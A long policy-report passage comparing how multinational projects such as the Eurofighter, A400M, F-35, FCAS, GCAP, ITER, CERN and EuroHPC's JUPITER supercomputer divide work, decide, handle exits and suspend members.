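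The evidence for the rule is poor. Nobody develops the same aircraft both alone and with partners, so economists cannot really calibrate it. Hartley himself tested the part about time with Braddon. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that more partners meant longer development, either in a small statistical sample or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. They acknowledge that data problems made the idea difficult to test, so they could have missed a real effect.

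The Rafale and the Eurofighter, the closest thing to a natural experiment, also count against the cube-root rule. France left the talks on a joint European fighter in 1985 and built the Rafale alone, while Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter. Under the rule, four partners should have taken about 59 per cent longer than one, but both aircraft received their main development contracts in 1988 and reached their first operational air force squadrons around 2006. Governments slowed both programmes when the Cold War ended, which may have hidden some of the difference.

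### Eurofighter: work in proportion to orders

The four Eurofighter partners divided the work in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. All four later cut their orders, and Germany cut the most.

| Country | Planned order | Share of work | Order after first cuts | Share that order would justify | Order agreed later | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 250 | 33% | 232 | 40% | 232 | 37% |
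| Germany | 250 | 33% | 140 | 24% | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 165 | 21% | 121 | 21% | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 13% | 87 | 15% | 87 | 14% |

Germany did not want to lose so much work. In early 1996, after long negotiations, it agreed to take another 40 aircraft, and the partners recalculated the shares. A rule meant to keep the division of work fair had given Germany a reason to order aircraft that its air force had been prepared to do without. The rule also gives every partner a reason to overstate its order at the start and cut it after its factories have their contracts.

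The partners also divided production of the aircraft. Italy makes the left wing and Spain the right one, and each of the four countries has its own final assembly line. Four lines cost more to equip than one, and workers on each get less practice. But a country that assembles its own aircraft keeps skills it will need for repairs and upgrades, so not all of the extra cost is wasted.

In 2011 the UK's National Audit Office reported that Britain expected to pay £20.2 billion to develop and buy 160 Eurofighters, £3.5 billion more than it had first approved for 232. The total had risen by about a fifth, but the cost per aircraft had risen 75 per cent, from £72 million to £126 million. Britain's share of development costs had roughly doubled to £6.7 billion. The aircraft reached the Royal Air Force in 2003, four and a half years late.

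The unit cost rose partly because Britain spread the same development bill over fewer aircraft. The auditors also blamed optimistic early decisions, and they criticised joint decision-making as complex and inefficient. The four governments had to agree on each major change to the contracts. The manufacturers owned Eurofighter GmbH, the company that was supposed to coordinate them, so it could hardly discipline one that delivered late.

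### A400M: a fixed price that did not hold

Seven governments tried to avoid these problems with the A400M, a military transport aircraft. In May 2003 OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint arms purchases, signed one contract with Airbus's military subsidiary on behalf of Germany, France, Spain, Britain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg. The contract covered 180 aircraft at a fixed price of about €20 billion, so the company would pay if costs rose. Airbus would assemble all the aircraft on one line in Seville.

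The A400M's arrangement was much tidier than the Eurofighter's, but politics still influenced the design. Pratt & Whitney Canada had initially offered a cheaper engine, but European governments wanted a European one. Airbus chose Europrop, a new consortium of four European manufacturers, which had to develop the most powerful turboprop in the West from scratch. Problems with the engine's control software helped delay the first flight from early 2008 to December 2009.

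By January 2009 Airbus's parent company, EADS, was asking to renegotiate the A400M contract. The governments could have held it to the contract and claimed damages, but they would have risked bankrupting the programme and perhaps crippling Europe's largest aerospace company. In March 2010 they agreed to pay €2 billion more, provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales, and waive the penalties for the delays so far. They did not sign the amended contract until April 2011. Germany and Britain together cut ten aircraft from their orders.

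France received the first aircraft in 2013, about four years late. Airbus's losses continued after the rescue, including a €2.2 billion charge in 2016, so the fixed price did protect taxpayers from much of the overrun, though it did not make the aircraft easier to build. A company can bear the risk of a fixed price only if it can survive the potential losses, and nobody knew how large those were because the engine was untested.

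### F-35: one leader and no guaranteed shares

The United States organised the F-35 very differently. Its Department of Defense runs the programme and Lockheed Martin is the main contractor. Eight other countries joined the development phase in three tiers. Britain, the only country in the first tier, contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands, in the second, paid roughly $1 billion and $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark, in the third, paid between $100 million and $200 million each. Countries in higher tiers got more staff in the programme office and more influence on requirements, but no veto.

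The F-35 partners were also not guaranteed a fixed share of the work. Their firms had to win contracts on price and quality, without the geographic return that ESA's members expect. Several governments complained when their companies won less than they had hoped, and Lockheed Martin then set some work aside for particular countries. The United States also had to make concessions on control. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave unless it received enough technical information to operate and maintain its aircraft independently.

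The F-35's costs still rose. In 2001 the Department of Defense expected to develop and buy 2,866 aircraft for $233 billion. By 2012, according to GAO, the plan was for 2,457 aircraft at $395.7 billion. The total cost had risen by 70 per cent while the number of aircraft had fallen by 14 per cent, so the cost per aircraft had roughly doubled. The figures include inflation, so the real overrun is smaller. The US Marine Corps and Air Force declared their versions ready for combat in 2015 and 2016, about five years late, and the Navy followed in 2019, about seven years late.

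Lateness has continued into production. Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, GAO found.

The foreign partners caused little of the F-35's delay and extra cost. The United States started producing the aircraft before it had finished testing it, and then had to modify jets that had already left the factory. It also asked for three versions: one for ordinary runways, one for aircraft carriers and one that can land vertically. In 2004 the vertical-landing version was so overweight that engineers had to redesign it, which delayed the other two. American taxpayers paid for most of the extra development because the partners had no obligation to share the cost.

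### Turkey's removal from the F-35

A lead partner can also remove another member. Turkey had helped to pay for the F-35's development, planned to buy about 100 aircraft and made more than 900 of their parts. But it bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and American officials feared that Russia would learn how to detect the F-35 if the system's radar operated alongside it. They warned Turkey for months and stopped its pilots' training. The first S-400 equipment arrived in Turkey on 12 July 2019, and on 17 July the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

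No other partner had to vote. The ITER treaty gives members no comparable way to remove one they no longer trust.

Replacing Turkey's factories in the F-35 supply chain took much longer than removing Turkey from the programme. The Department of Defense expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving the work elsewhere and hoped to finish by March 2020, but it accepted Turkish parts under existing contracts into 2022. The separation was far more expensive for Turkey, which American officials estimated would lose more than $9 billion of future work.

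### RAND's comparison of joint and single-service aircraft

The F-35's three versions raise the question of whether sharing a design adds costs even within one country. The American research institute RAND examined this for the US Air Force in its 2013 report *Do Joint Fighter Programs Save Money?*, in which "joint" means shared between American armed services, not between governments.

The researchers compared four joint aircraft programmes (the F-35, the V-22 tiltrotor, the T-6A trainer and the E-8 radar aircraft) with four run by a single service (the F-22 and F/A-18E/F fighters, the C-17 transport and the T-45 trainer). Nine years after the start of full development, cost estimates had grown by an average of 65 per cent for the joint programmes and 24 per cent for the single-service ones.

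Because of that difference, a joint programme must start with a much lower estimate than separate programmes if it is to save money. Suppose two services expect to spend $100 billion in total on separate aircraft. With average single-service cost growth, they end up paying $124 billion. A joint programme whose costs grow by 65 per cent will cost no more than that only if its first estimate is $75 billion or less, a quarter below the estimate for separate aircraft. RAND concluded that joint programmes could not save enough in development, production and operation to make up for their extra cost growth, and that the F-35 was not on course to cost less over its lifetime than separate fighters would have.

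Stanley Horowitz of the Institute for Defense Analyses, another research organisation that works for the US government, called the study "very creative in building a credible estimate" of cost growth in joint programmes. But eight aircraft is a very small sample. The F-35 is one of the four joint programmes, so its own cost growth raises the average used to judge it. The V-22, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, was a new kind of aircraft and would probably have been expensive for a single service too.

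The services in the study all answered to one government, used one currency and had no rival national industries to satisfy, yet their joint programmes still did worse. The most likely reason is that services with different needs kept asking for different things from a single design. Countries can have the same problem, and if they do, changing the voting rules won't remove it.

### Dassault, Airbus and the end of the Franco-German fighter

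France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter, and Spain joined later. The plan centred on a new crewed fighter, with drones to accompany it and a secure network, called the combat cloud, to connect them all.

Dassault, the French company that makes the Rafale, was supposed to lead work on the fighter. But France, Germany and Spain had agreed to equal shares, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so it had two thirds of the work and most of the say in decisions. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, wanted the power to choose suppliers and settle design questions. Airbus and the German government saw this as an attempt to rewrite the agreement. Both sides could cite it in their favour, because the governments had promised France leadership and Germany equality without deciding which took priority.

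Airbus and Dassault could not settle their dispute over the joint fighter, and months of attempts by President Macron and Chancellor Merz also failed. In June 2026 the two leaders abandoned the fighter, which was part of a programme worth about €100 billion (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The companies had shaken hands on the plan at the Berlin air show eight years earlier (Aviation Week, *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*).

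The German government blamed the companies. An official quoted in AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* said the leaders had concluded that the firms "will not be able to come together". That was part of the reason, but the two air forces also wanted different aircraft. France needs a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. Merz said Germany needed neither capability, and publicly questioned whether it needed a new crewed fighter at all. France had left the Eurofighter talks in 1985 over similar disputes about a carrier-capable design and who would lead it. A clearer chain of command would have ended the argument between the companies sooner, but at least one country would still have received an aircraft that didn't suit its needs.

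Dassault also had little reason to accept a minor role, because it had an unusually good alternative. It had designed and built the Rafale without foreign partners and could reasonably expect France to order a successor on the same terms. Neither government could make the two firms trust each other.

The combat cloud and other parts of the system are to continue under the FCAS name. Two days after the split became public, Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reported that Airbus and seven other companies, most of them German, were forming "Team Gen 6" to build their own fighter. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) reported that the existing contracts were due to expire by the end of 2026, and that German and Spanish firms wanted public funding to continue so that they would not lose what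 they had already developed.

### The British-Italian-Japanese programme

Britain, Italy and Japan started their own fighter, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in December 2022, and aim to have it in service by 2035. They also insist on being equal partners, but they have put the customer's side of the programme into one organisation and the manufacturer's side into another.

The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) creates a treaty body, the GCAP International Government Organisation, to represent the three countries as the customer. Each country sends an equal number of representatives to its steering committee, which elects a chief executive to run an agency based in Britain. The agency turns the countries' requirements into packages of work, negotiates and signs the contracts, supervises the companies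 and manages a common budget. ITER's central organisation has no such control over most of its suppliers.

The manufacturers work through Edgewing, a joint company owned equally by Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement, which is responsible for the design throughout the aircraft's life. Engineers from the three countries therefore work for one company, and its chief executive can settle a technical dispute without waiting for three boards to negotiate. Dassault and Airbus never gave up that much independence on the Franco-German fighter.

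The treaty leaves some of the most difficult matters, including the steering committee's voting rules and each country's contribution, to later arrangements between the governments. It requires a balance of nationalities among the agency's senior managers. Edgewing plans to subcontract manufacturing to its owners and other firms, so the three countries could still argue over who makes which parts of the aircraft.

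The first serious delay came from Britain's budget. Britain took months longer than planned to publish its defence investment plan, and could not commit its share of the next contract without it. The partners gave the companies a temporary contract worth £686 million, which ran until 30 June 2026. Britain published the plan that day, with £8.6 billion for the fighter over four years. Three days later the agency awarded Edgewing £4.6 billion for 18 months of work (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Japan's prime minister had reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain over the funding.

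Once the money arrived, the joint company, Edgewing, could act quickly, and by 11 September it had awarded an 18-month contract for the aircraft's sensors and communications to a consortium of electronics firms from the three countries (WebWire, *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*).

It is too early to say whether any of this will produce an aircraft on time. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025) called the 2035 date ambitious. Forces News reported that, to meet it, the partners would have to develop the main aircraft in half the time the F-35 and Eurofighter took.

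### Should Germany join?

In October 2026 Britain offered Germany a way into GCAP. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects to choose by the end of March 2027 between joining and backing a separate Airbus fighter with other European partners, according to aero.de's *Pistorius* (2026). He ruled out a purely German project as too much for the country's industry. He also said Germany had to check whether joining GCAP would cause a delay that the existing partners could hardly accept.

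Under Hartley's rule, going from three equal partners to four should raise the total cost of development by 15 per cent, cut each existing partner's bill by 13 per cent and add 10 per cent to the time, or about 16 months over the 13 years from 2022 to 2035. The evidence for the rule is too weak to rely on that figure, and the delay could be longer because Germany would join after the others had agreed on the requirements and divided much of the work.

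D'Urso (2026), in *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions*, reported that Italy supports full GCAP membership for Germany, with observer status as a first step. Canada had already become the programme's first observer in July, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Canada becomes first observer to British-Italian-Japanese GCAP fighter project*. Observers can learn about the aircraft but cannot hold up decisions, which suits partners worried about delays.

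German industry is less keen. *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026) reported that in late October Airbus was exploring possible roles but did not want to be a junior partner. Dassault had refused a similar position under Airbus in the Franco-German fighter programme. *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026) reported that by the end of November employee representatives at Airbus's Manching site had rejected joining, and that a Christian Democrat member of parliament responsible for air force matters preferred to work with Spain and Sweden.

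### How long the decisions took

These programmes faced different problems, so their decision times are only roughly comparable. The differences are still large.

| Decision | Who had to agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Turkey from the F-35 | the US government | 5 days after the first S-400 delivery, following months of warnings |
| Creating GCAP's treaty body | three governments | about a year from launch to signature |
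| Rescuing the A400M | seven governments and EADS | 27 months from EADS's proposal to the amended contract |
| Redividing work on the Eurofighter | four governments | several years |
| Settling control of the FCAS fighter | three governments and two companies | abandoned after eight years |

A lead partner that needed nobody's consent made the quickest decision. Among programmes whose partners have equal rights, GCAP has moved faster than FCAS. It probably helped that GCAP has a single agency and a joint company, that its members wanted fairly similar aircraft, and that Britain and Italy had already learned from the Eurofighter how badly separate national companies coordinate.

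Faster decisions did not bring lower costs. The F-35 had the clearest leadership of these programmes, yet its cost per aircraft roughly doubled, while Britain's cost per Eurofighter rose by 75 per cent. The two figures use different prices and starting points, so they do not prove that clear leadership made cost growth worse. But the United States used its freedom to decide quickly by starting production before testing was finished, and no partner could stop it.

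## When members leave, are suspended or return

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme without needing another partner's vote. ITER's members could not do the same to Russia, because their treaty has no expulsion clause and every member, including Russia, would have to ratify an amendment adding one. CERN's members can, by a two-thirds vote, expel a country that fails to meet its obligations.

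### What the exit clauses allow

The ITER treaty, whose text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has stricter withdrawal rules than CERN's founding convention.

| Rule | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Who may leave | any member except Europe, the host | any member |
| Earliest notice | ten years after the treaty took effect (2017) | seven years after (1961), or later if the Council sets a minimum period for a programme |
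| When exit takes effect | end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice | the same |
| What the leaver still owes | its construction contribution, plus decommissioning if it leaves during operation | nothing specified |
| Penalty for arrears | none in the treaty | loss of vote once the debt exceeds two years' contributions |
| Unresolved disputes | arbitration, if both sides agree to it | International Court of Justice, unless the members agree otherwise |

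The negotiators probably meant ITER's ten-year bar on withdrawal to cover construction, since in 2006 they expected the machine to start in 2016. The machine is now due to start in 2034, but the bar expired in 2017. Every member except Europe has been free to give notice since then, but none has left.

A stronger reason to stay is that a member that left now would still owe the rest of its construction contribution. It would save only its later costs, mainly its 10 or 13 per cent share of operation. To avoid decommissioning costs too, its withdrawal would have to take effect before operation begins. If operation begins in 2034, the member would have to give notice by the end of 2032.

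The treaty doesn't settle how large the debt would be. Leaving does not affect a member's construction contribution, but the treaty doesn't specify whether the former member must share in cost increases that the others approve later. If the former member refused to pay, the others could ask for mediation but could not force it into arbitration. It would also keep its free research licences for inventions the others had already made for ITER, and they would keep theirs for its inventions.

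### The United States leaves ITER and comes back

The United States left ITER in 1998, before this treaty existed. It had been designing the reactor with Europe, Japan and Russia since 1992, under an agreement that did not commit anyone to build it. When the agreement expired that July, Congress would not pay for American participation in an extension. The planned reactor was very expensive, and Congress had already cut the national fusion budget.

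The other three partners continued without the Americans and produced the smaller design of 2001, at roughly half the cost. They dropped the goal of ignition, in which the fuel keeps itself hot without outside heating, and aimed instead for fusion power ten times the heating power supplied. In January 2003 President Bush announced that the United States would rejoin the negotiations.

The United States lost its say in the redesign by leaving, although the redesign met its main objection. The remaining partners lost American money and expertise, but no component was missing because construction had not started. The other governments were also worried about the cost and might have demanded a cheaper machine anyway, so it is unclear whether the American exit made ITER affordable.

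### Spain's fourteen years outside CERN

Spain joined CERN in the early 1960s and soon had trouble paying. *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (Aguilar-Benitez, 2023) puts its share at 4.2 per cent, or about CHF 3 million a year. The Council reduced Spain's contribution by 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966. Spain then asked for a 35 per cent reduction from 1967, but the finance committee refused, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. The Council allowed 20 per cent for 1967 and again for 1968.

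In the summer of 1968, Spain asked CERN to halve its contribution for the next five years and said it would otherwise leave. It asked CERN to put its notice on hold while it looked for a solution, and confirmed only in June 1969 that it had left on 31 December 1968. Under the convention's current wording, which dates from 1971, a notice given in August 1968 would not have taken effect until the end of 1969.

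Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that Spain said it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron. Aguilar-Benitez, a Spanish particle physicist who was a student at the time, says Spain was also aggrieved that the site it had offered for the accelerator, at El Escorial, had not made the shortlist. He suspects that this grievance was more a pretext than a reason.

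The split hurt Spain's physicists much more than it hurt CERN, which built the accelerator without Spain. Three researchers left the particle physics group at Spain's nuclear laboratory, and some doctoral students stayed at CERN or went elsewhere. The few who remained in Madrid analysed photographs from CERN's detectors, with a lot of help from a group at CERN.

Spain rejoined CERN in January 1983, when the laboratory's budget had stopped growing in real terms. The convention requires countries that join late to help pay for existing equipment, but the Council reduced Spain's regular contributions, which started at 30 per cent of the normal amount and rose to 83 per cent over six years. CERN's *Spain rejoins* describes the return as a "renaissance" for particle physics in Spain. Spanish industry later built a third of the cryostats (insulated vessels that keep magnets cold) for the Large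 Hadron Collider's main bending magnets.

### Britain and Switzerland leave through Euratom

Britain and Switzerland took part in ITER through Euratom, not as members themselves, so they could drop out without using the treaty's exit clause. Britain stopped being a member of Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency for ITER, in January 2020, when it left the EU and Euratom. In September 2023 it decided to pursue its own fusion strategy instead of associating with Euratom's programme.

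Europe still owed five elevenths of ITER's construction after Britain left, so the remaining countries had to cover whatever Britain would have paid through the EU budget. Losing Britain's membership fee to Fusion for Energy mattered much less, because all the national members together pay only a tenth of its administrative budget, or roughly €8 million a year at the 2025 level.

Britain gained full control over its fusion spending but lost its vote on how Europe builds its part of ITER. Its own programme may prove a better investment, especially if a smaller machine reaches useful results before ITER does, but it is too early to tell.

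Switzerland left Fusion for Energy involuntarily. Its cooperation agreement expired in December 2020, and the EU would not conclude a new one while the two sides were arguing about their wider relationship. They signed an agreement in November 2025, and Switzerland rejoined on 1 January 2026. E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026) explains that Swiss companies can again bid for Fusion for Energy's contracts, Swiss citizens can work there, and the Swiss government has a seat on its board.

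Swiss companies missed a large market. Fusion for Energy spent nearly €5.6 billion between 2018 and 2024, and Switzerland was excluded for the last four of those years. ITER also lost access to some suppliers. The exclusion gained neither side anything in fusion research, because the dispute was about other matters.

### Why CERN could end its cooperation with Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN. According to CERN's *Russian Federation*, the country became an observer in 1991 and took part in experiments under separate agreements. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status.

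Ending cooperation with Russia was legally simple for CERN. CERN's cooperation agreements normally last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Council decided to let Russia's agreement lapse, and cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024.

CERN kept working with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but that tradition of working across political divides did not guarantee Russia's place in 2024. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, CERN physicists were working at a Soviet accelerator. According to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), whose author came to CERN as a student that year, the experiment continued, and the only significant disruption was a two-year delay to a joint summer school.

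The lost funding was also manageable. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that CERN and its partners had to replace CHF 2.3 million a year for running the experiments and CHF 50 million of parts for upgrades. *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024), an AFP report in Dawn, put the upgrades at CHF 40 million and quoted a CERN official who expected no delay. The higher upgrade figure is only about 4 per cent of what CERN's members pay in a year.

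Individual researchers suffered more. About 90 scientists found posts with European or American institutes and could stay, but roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN let the students use its data for another year to finish their theses.

CERN also made a large exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation near Moscow with its own cooperation agreement. Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its staff. Existing joint work continues, but CERN will not start new projects with the institute. Critics, including Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on the ATLAS experiment, point out that the institute works with dozens of Russian institutes under sanctions. Supporters want to keep one channel of contact open for after the war.

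### Why Russia is still a full member of ITER

FAIR, the German accelerator project, shows that the usual explanation for Russia's continued membership of ITER is incomplete. That explanation is that Russia has treaty rights at ITER and supplies parts that nobody else could easily replace.

Russia signed FAIR's founding agreement in 2010 and promised 17.3 per cent of the construction cost, or €178 million, according to Cramer in *Russia’s invasion has upended the politics of Europe’s largest research facilities*. It was also making components for the accelerators and experiments. The other European shareholders suspended all cooperation on 17 March 2022 (FAIR, 2022), and contracts with Russian manufacturers have since ended.

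Russia still has its legal rights. FAIR says the convention remains valid, the state nuclear company Rosatom remains a shareholder, and independent lawyers see no grounds for excluding it. When members of the Bundestag asked whether Russian participation was still appropriate, the German government classified its answer.

| Project | Russia's formal position | What the partners still needed in 2022 | What happened |
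|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | observer with an expiring agreement | modest payments and upgrade parts | cooperation ended in 2024 |
| FAIR | treaty partner and shareholder | money and components | cooperation suspended, shareholding remains |
| European XFEL | treaty partner | little for construction, which was finished | no new agreements, Russian scientists lost access |
| ITER | full member | magnets, other components, cash and votes | full participation continues |

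A treaty can thus protect a country's membership without protecting its participation. The European XFEL could restrict Russia at little immediate cost because Russia had already paid for its part of the construction. In March 2022 the XFEL's managers said they would not sign new agreements with Russian institutes, and T-invariant's *Non-free laser on free electrons* describes how Russian scientists lost access.

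ITER depended on Russian parts. In 2022 Science|Business reported that a giant magnet coil due to leave St Petersburg in May did not sail until autumn because sanctions made it hard to find a ship. Deliveries by land were weeks late. These delays did not hold up the whole project, because workers did not need the coil for several years. But replacing a nearly finished magnet would have taken much longer than waiting for it.

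The other members matter at least as much. Germany pays about 70 per cent of FAIR's original cost and could act with its European partners. Europe pays less than half of ITER's cost and has one of seven seats on the Council. China and India also have seats and have not joined the sanctions. The Council also needs Russia's vote to approve the total budget and appoint the next Director-General. Trying to exclude Russia could have blocked decisions that Europe, as host, badly needed.

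The EU did suspend Russia from its own research programmes, where Russia had no such veto. At ITER, relations with Russia have become closer. In June 2026 the ITER Organization signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on research, training and information exchange, and in July Russia's science minister visited the site (Andersen, 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). The ban on expelling members did not oblige ITER to sign the agreement or host the visit. Some members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to phase out its dependence on Russia in the project.

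Europe does have one milder option, because the treaty lets members refuse to transfer equipment or technology if doing so would break their export control laws. A member can therefore withhold sensitive items from Russia while both remain in ITER.

### Paying late or paying less

Formal exits are rare. Governments more often remain members but pay late, pay less or withdraw a promise before it becomes binding. After rejoining CERN, Spain fell behind on its payments in 1992 and 1993. It agreed to clear the debt, and in return the Council cut Spain's contributions by an average of 23 per cent over five years. Spain was to repay the difference by 1999.

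In 1968 Spain asked for a larger reduction, threatened to leave and lost its membership. In 1994 it got much of what it wanted and stayed, which sets a poor incentive for the countries that pay on time.

Spain fell behind again in 2011 and 2012, and by November 2012 it owed CHF 137 million. If its annual contribution was close to the CHF 85 million it paid in 2023, the debt equalled about nineteen months of contributions, not quite enough for it to lose its vote. In 2023, Aguilar-Benitez called it an "obvious conclusion" that Spain was "not the most reliable partner".

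Such shortfalls can also change who has influence. After the 2008 financial crisis, Spain, Italy and others reduced their promised contributions to the European XFEL. Cramer reports that Russia filled the gap with €250 million and became the second-largest contributor. By 2022, the other partners were trying to limit Russia's role.

Exit clauses do not stop members from underpaying while they stay. Europe is the only member that can never withdraw from ITER, yet the EU cut Fusion for Energy's budget by more than €1 billion. ITER's expected cash shortfall from 2026 also came from members that had not given notice of withdrawal. Underpayment appeals to parliaments because their countries' scientists keep their access and their companies keep their contracts, while all members share the cost of the delay.

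### Whether a hard exit protects a project

CERN's experience suggests that a successful laboratory can keep its members without forcing them to stay. Only Yugoslavia (in 1961) and Spain have left. The others have had good reason to stay, because if they left, their physicists would lose access to a working machine within two years.

A project is more vulnerable to withdrawals during construction, when it offers nothing yet that a member would miss. It therefore makes sense to require members who leave to pay for what they promised to build. This requirement may have helped keep ITER together, although nobody has tested whether a former member would pay. The ban on early withdrawal did less because it expired halfway through construction.

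ITER's mistake was to make expulsion impossible as well, and to leave late payers with full voting rights. CERN's rules are better on both points. Those rules alone would not have solved the problem of Russia, because a country can keep paying its contributions after invading its neighbour. A new project would need a rule for suspending such a member, agreed before anyone knows which country it will affect.

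Even ITER's members can leave by waiting for the treaty to expire in 2042. The treaty reserves its last five years for shutting the machine down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. To extend the treaty, the Council must vote unanimously by 2036, only two years after research is due to begin. If one member refuses, shutdown could start in 2037, two years before ITER is due to burn deuterium and tritium.

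## EuroHPC: how quickly European governments have bought supercomputers together

Since 2018, European governments have bought supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). AI companies train models on very similar hardware, so of the projects in this report, EuroHPC comes closest to shared AI infrastructure. By September 2025 it had bought 11 machines, three of which ranked among the ten fastest in the world, according to EuroHPC's *JUPITER* (2025).

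EuroHPC's members buy their hardware from a vendor, while ITER's members have to invent theirs and divide the manufacturing among their factories. A consortium of Eviden and ParTec supplied the largest EuroHPC machine, JUPITER, under a single main contract. Nearly all of JUPITER's computing power comes from chips made by the American company Nvidia.

### Votes, costs and computing time

EuroHPC bought JUPITER under a 2021 EU regulation. The regulation lists EuroHPC's members as the EU, 29 European countries and up to four more countries that qualify by joining EU funding programmes. Industry associations are also members but have no vote.

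The European Commission holds half the votes on the Governing Board and must cast them as a block, so nothing passes without its support. The countries hold the other half, and how they divide it depends on the decision.

| Decision | How the countries' votes count | What must agree, besides the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, including the choice of director | equally | half of the countries |
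| Plans for new machines and choice of host | EU countries only | 55% of them, with 65% of their population |
| Launching a tender and choosing the supplier | by what each pays towards that machine | enough to reach 75% of all votes |

The rule for tenders helps EuroHPC act quickly. Germany was the only country paying for JUPITER, so it held all the votes allotted to countries on the purchase. The Commission and Germany had to agree, but no other government could delay the contract.

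The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running one of the largest machines, and up to 35 per cent for a mid-sized one. The host country, or a group of countries that includes it, pays the rest. Each side receives computing time in proportion to its payment, so Germany and the EU each get half of JUPITER's time. Researchers from any EU country can apply for the EU's half, and public-sector users pay nothing for it. Commercial users pay market prices and can use at most a fifth of the EU's half. On JUPITER, that is a tenth of the total time, or the equivalent of about 2,400 chips running continuously.

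Countries therefore get computing time for their money and have less need for a rule like ESA's geographic return. EuroHPC still spreads its sites around. A country selected to host a machine must wait five years before it can compete to host one of the next generation. This gives more countries a turn, but a team that has just learned to install a very large machine cannot use that experience on the next one.

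Leaving EuroHPC is also much easier than leaving ITER. A member can leave on six months' notice and owes only what the organisation had already approved or incurred. The board can remove a member that does not meet its obligations.

### JUPITER from call to inauguration

In December 2021, EuroHPC invited countries to apply to host its first exascale machine, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second (one exaflop). On 15 June 2022, EuroHPC JU (2022) announced that it had chosen the supercomputing centre at Forschungszentrum Jülich in Germany. Other governments were already ahead. Data Center Dynamics reported that Frontier, a US government machine, had reached 1.102 exaflops, and that China had quietly run two exascale systems for over a year.

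EuroHPC and Jülich signed a hosting agreement that December. The European Commission put the maximum budget at €500 million, half from the EU and a quarter each from Germany's federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. A month later, EuroHPC JU's *New call for tender* (2023) estimated that buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine would cost €273 million. EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) gives the same budget for the contract, which the partners signed on 3 October 2023. The inauguration announcement gives no final cost, so it is unclear whether the price changed.

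When the contract was signed, Forschungszentrum Jülich expected JUPITER to launch in 2024 (*Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks*, 2023). Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated it on 5 September 2025, at least eight months late. Its main part has 5,884 nodes (individual computers) with four Nvidia chips each, about 23,500 chips in total, and a power limit of 17 megawatts. JUPITER reached one exaflop that November. In December, *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) reported that the first selected research teams were still preparing for their production runs.

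| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the host | December 2021 to June 2022 | 6 |
| Negotiating the hosting agreement | June to December 2022 | 6 |
| Tender and contract | December 2022 to October 2023 | 10 |
| Ordering and building the data centre | October 2023 to September 2024 | 11 |
| Delivery, installation and testing | September 2024 to September 2025 | 12 |

Almost half of the 45 months passed before EuroHPC ordered anything, partly because the regulation requires a signed hosting agreement before a tender can begin. The tender call was open for less than four weeks. Choosing the supplier and agreeing the contract then took nearly eight months.

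Jülich's specialists had worked hard to compare the bids fairly. They ranked them mainly by how much computing each machine would do over its lifetime, taking energy use into account, and measured this with 12 applications from different fields and seven technical tests. Only two of the 12 applications were AI programs, and the others included climate models and particle physics simulations. A company that only wanted to train AI models could have used a much shorter list.

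The data centre had a separate contract from the computer. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024) announced it in January 2024, more than three months after the computer contract, and said the federal research ministry would pay for the centre. Eviden supplied the centre as containers, which workers placed on a concrete foundation. Herten and colleagues date the data centre to September 2024, though some building work may have continued after that.

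From May 2024, Jülich ran a 48-node test system with the same design as the full machine, and researchers began adapting their software while they waited for it.

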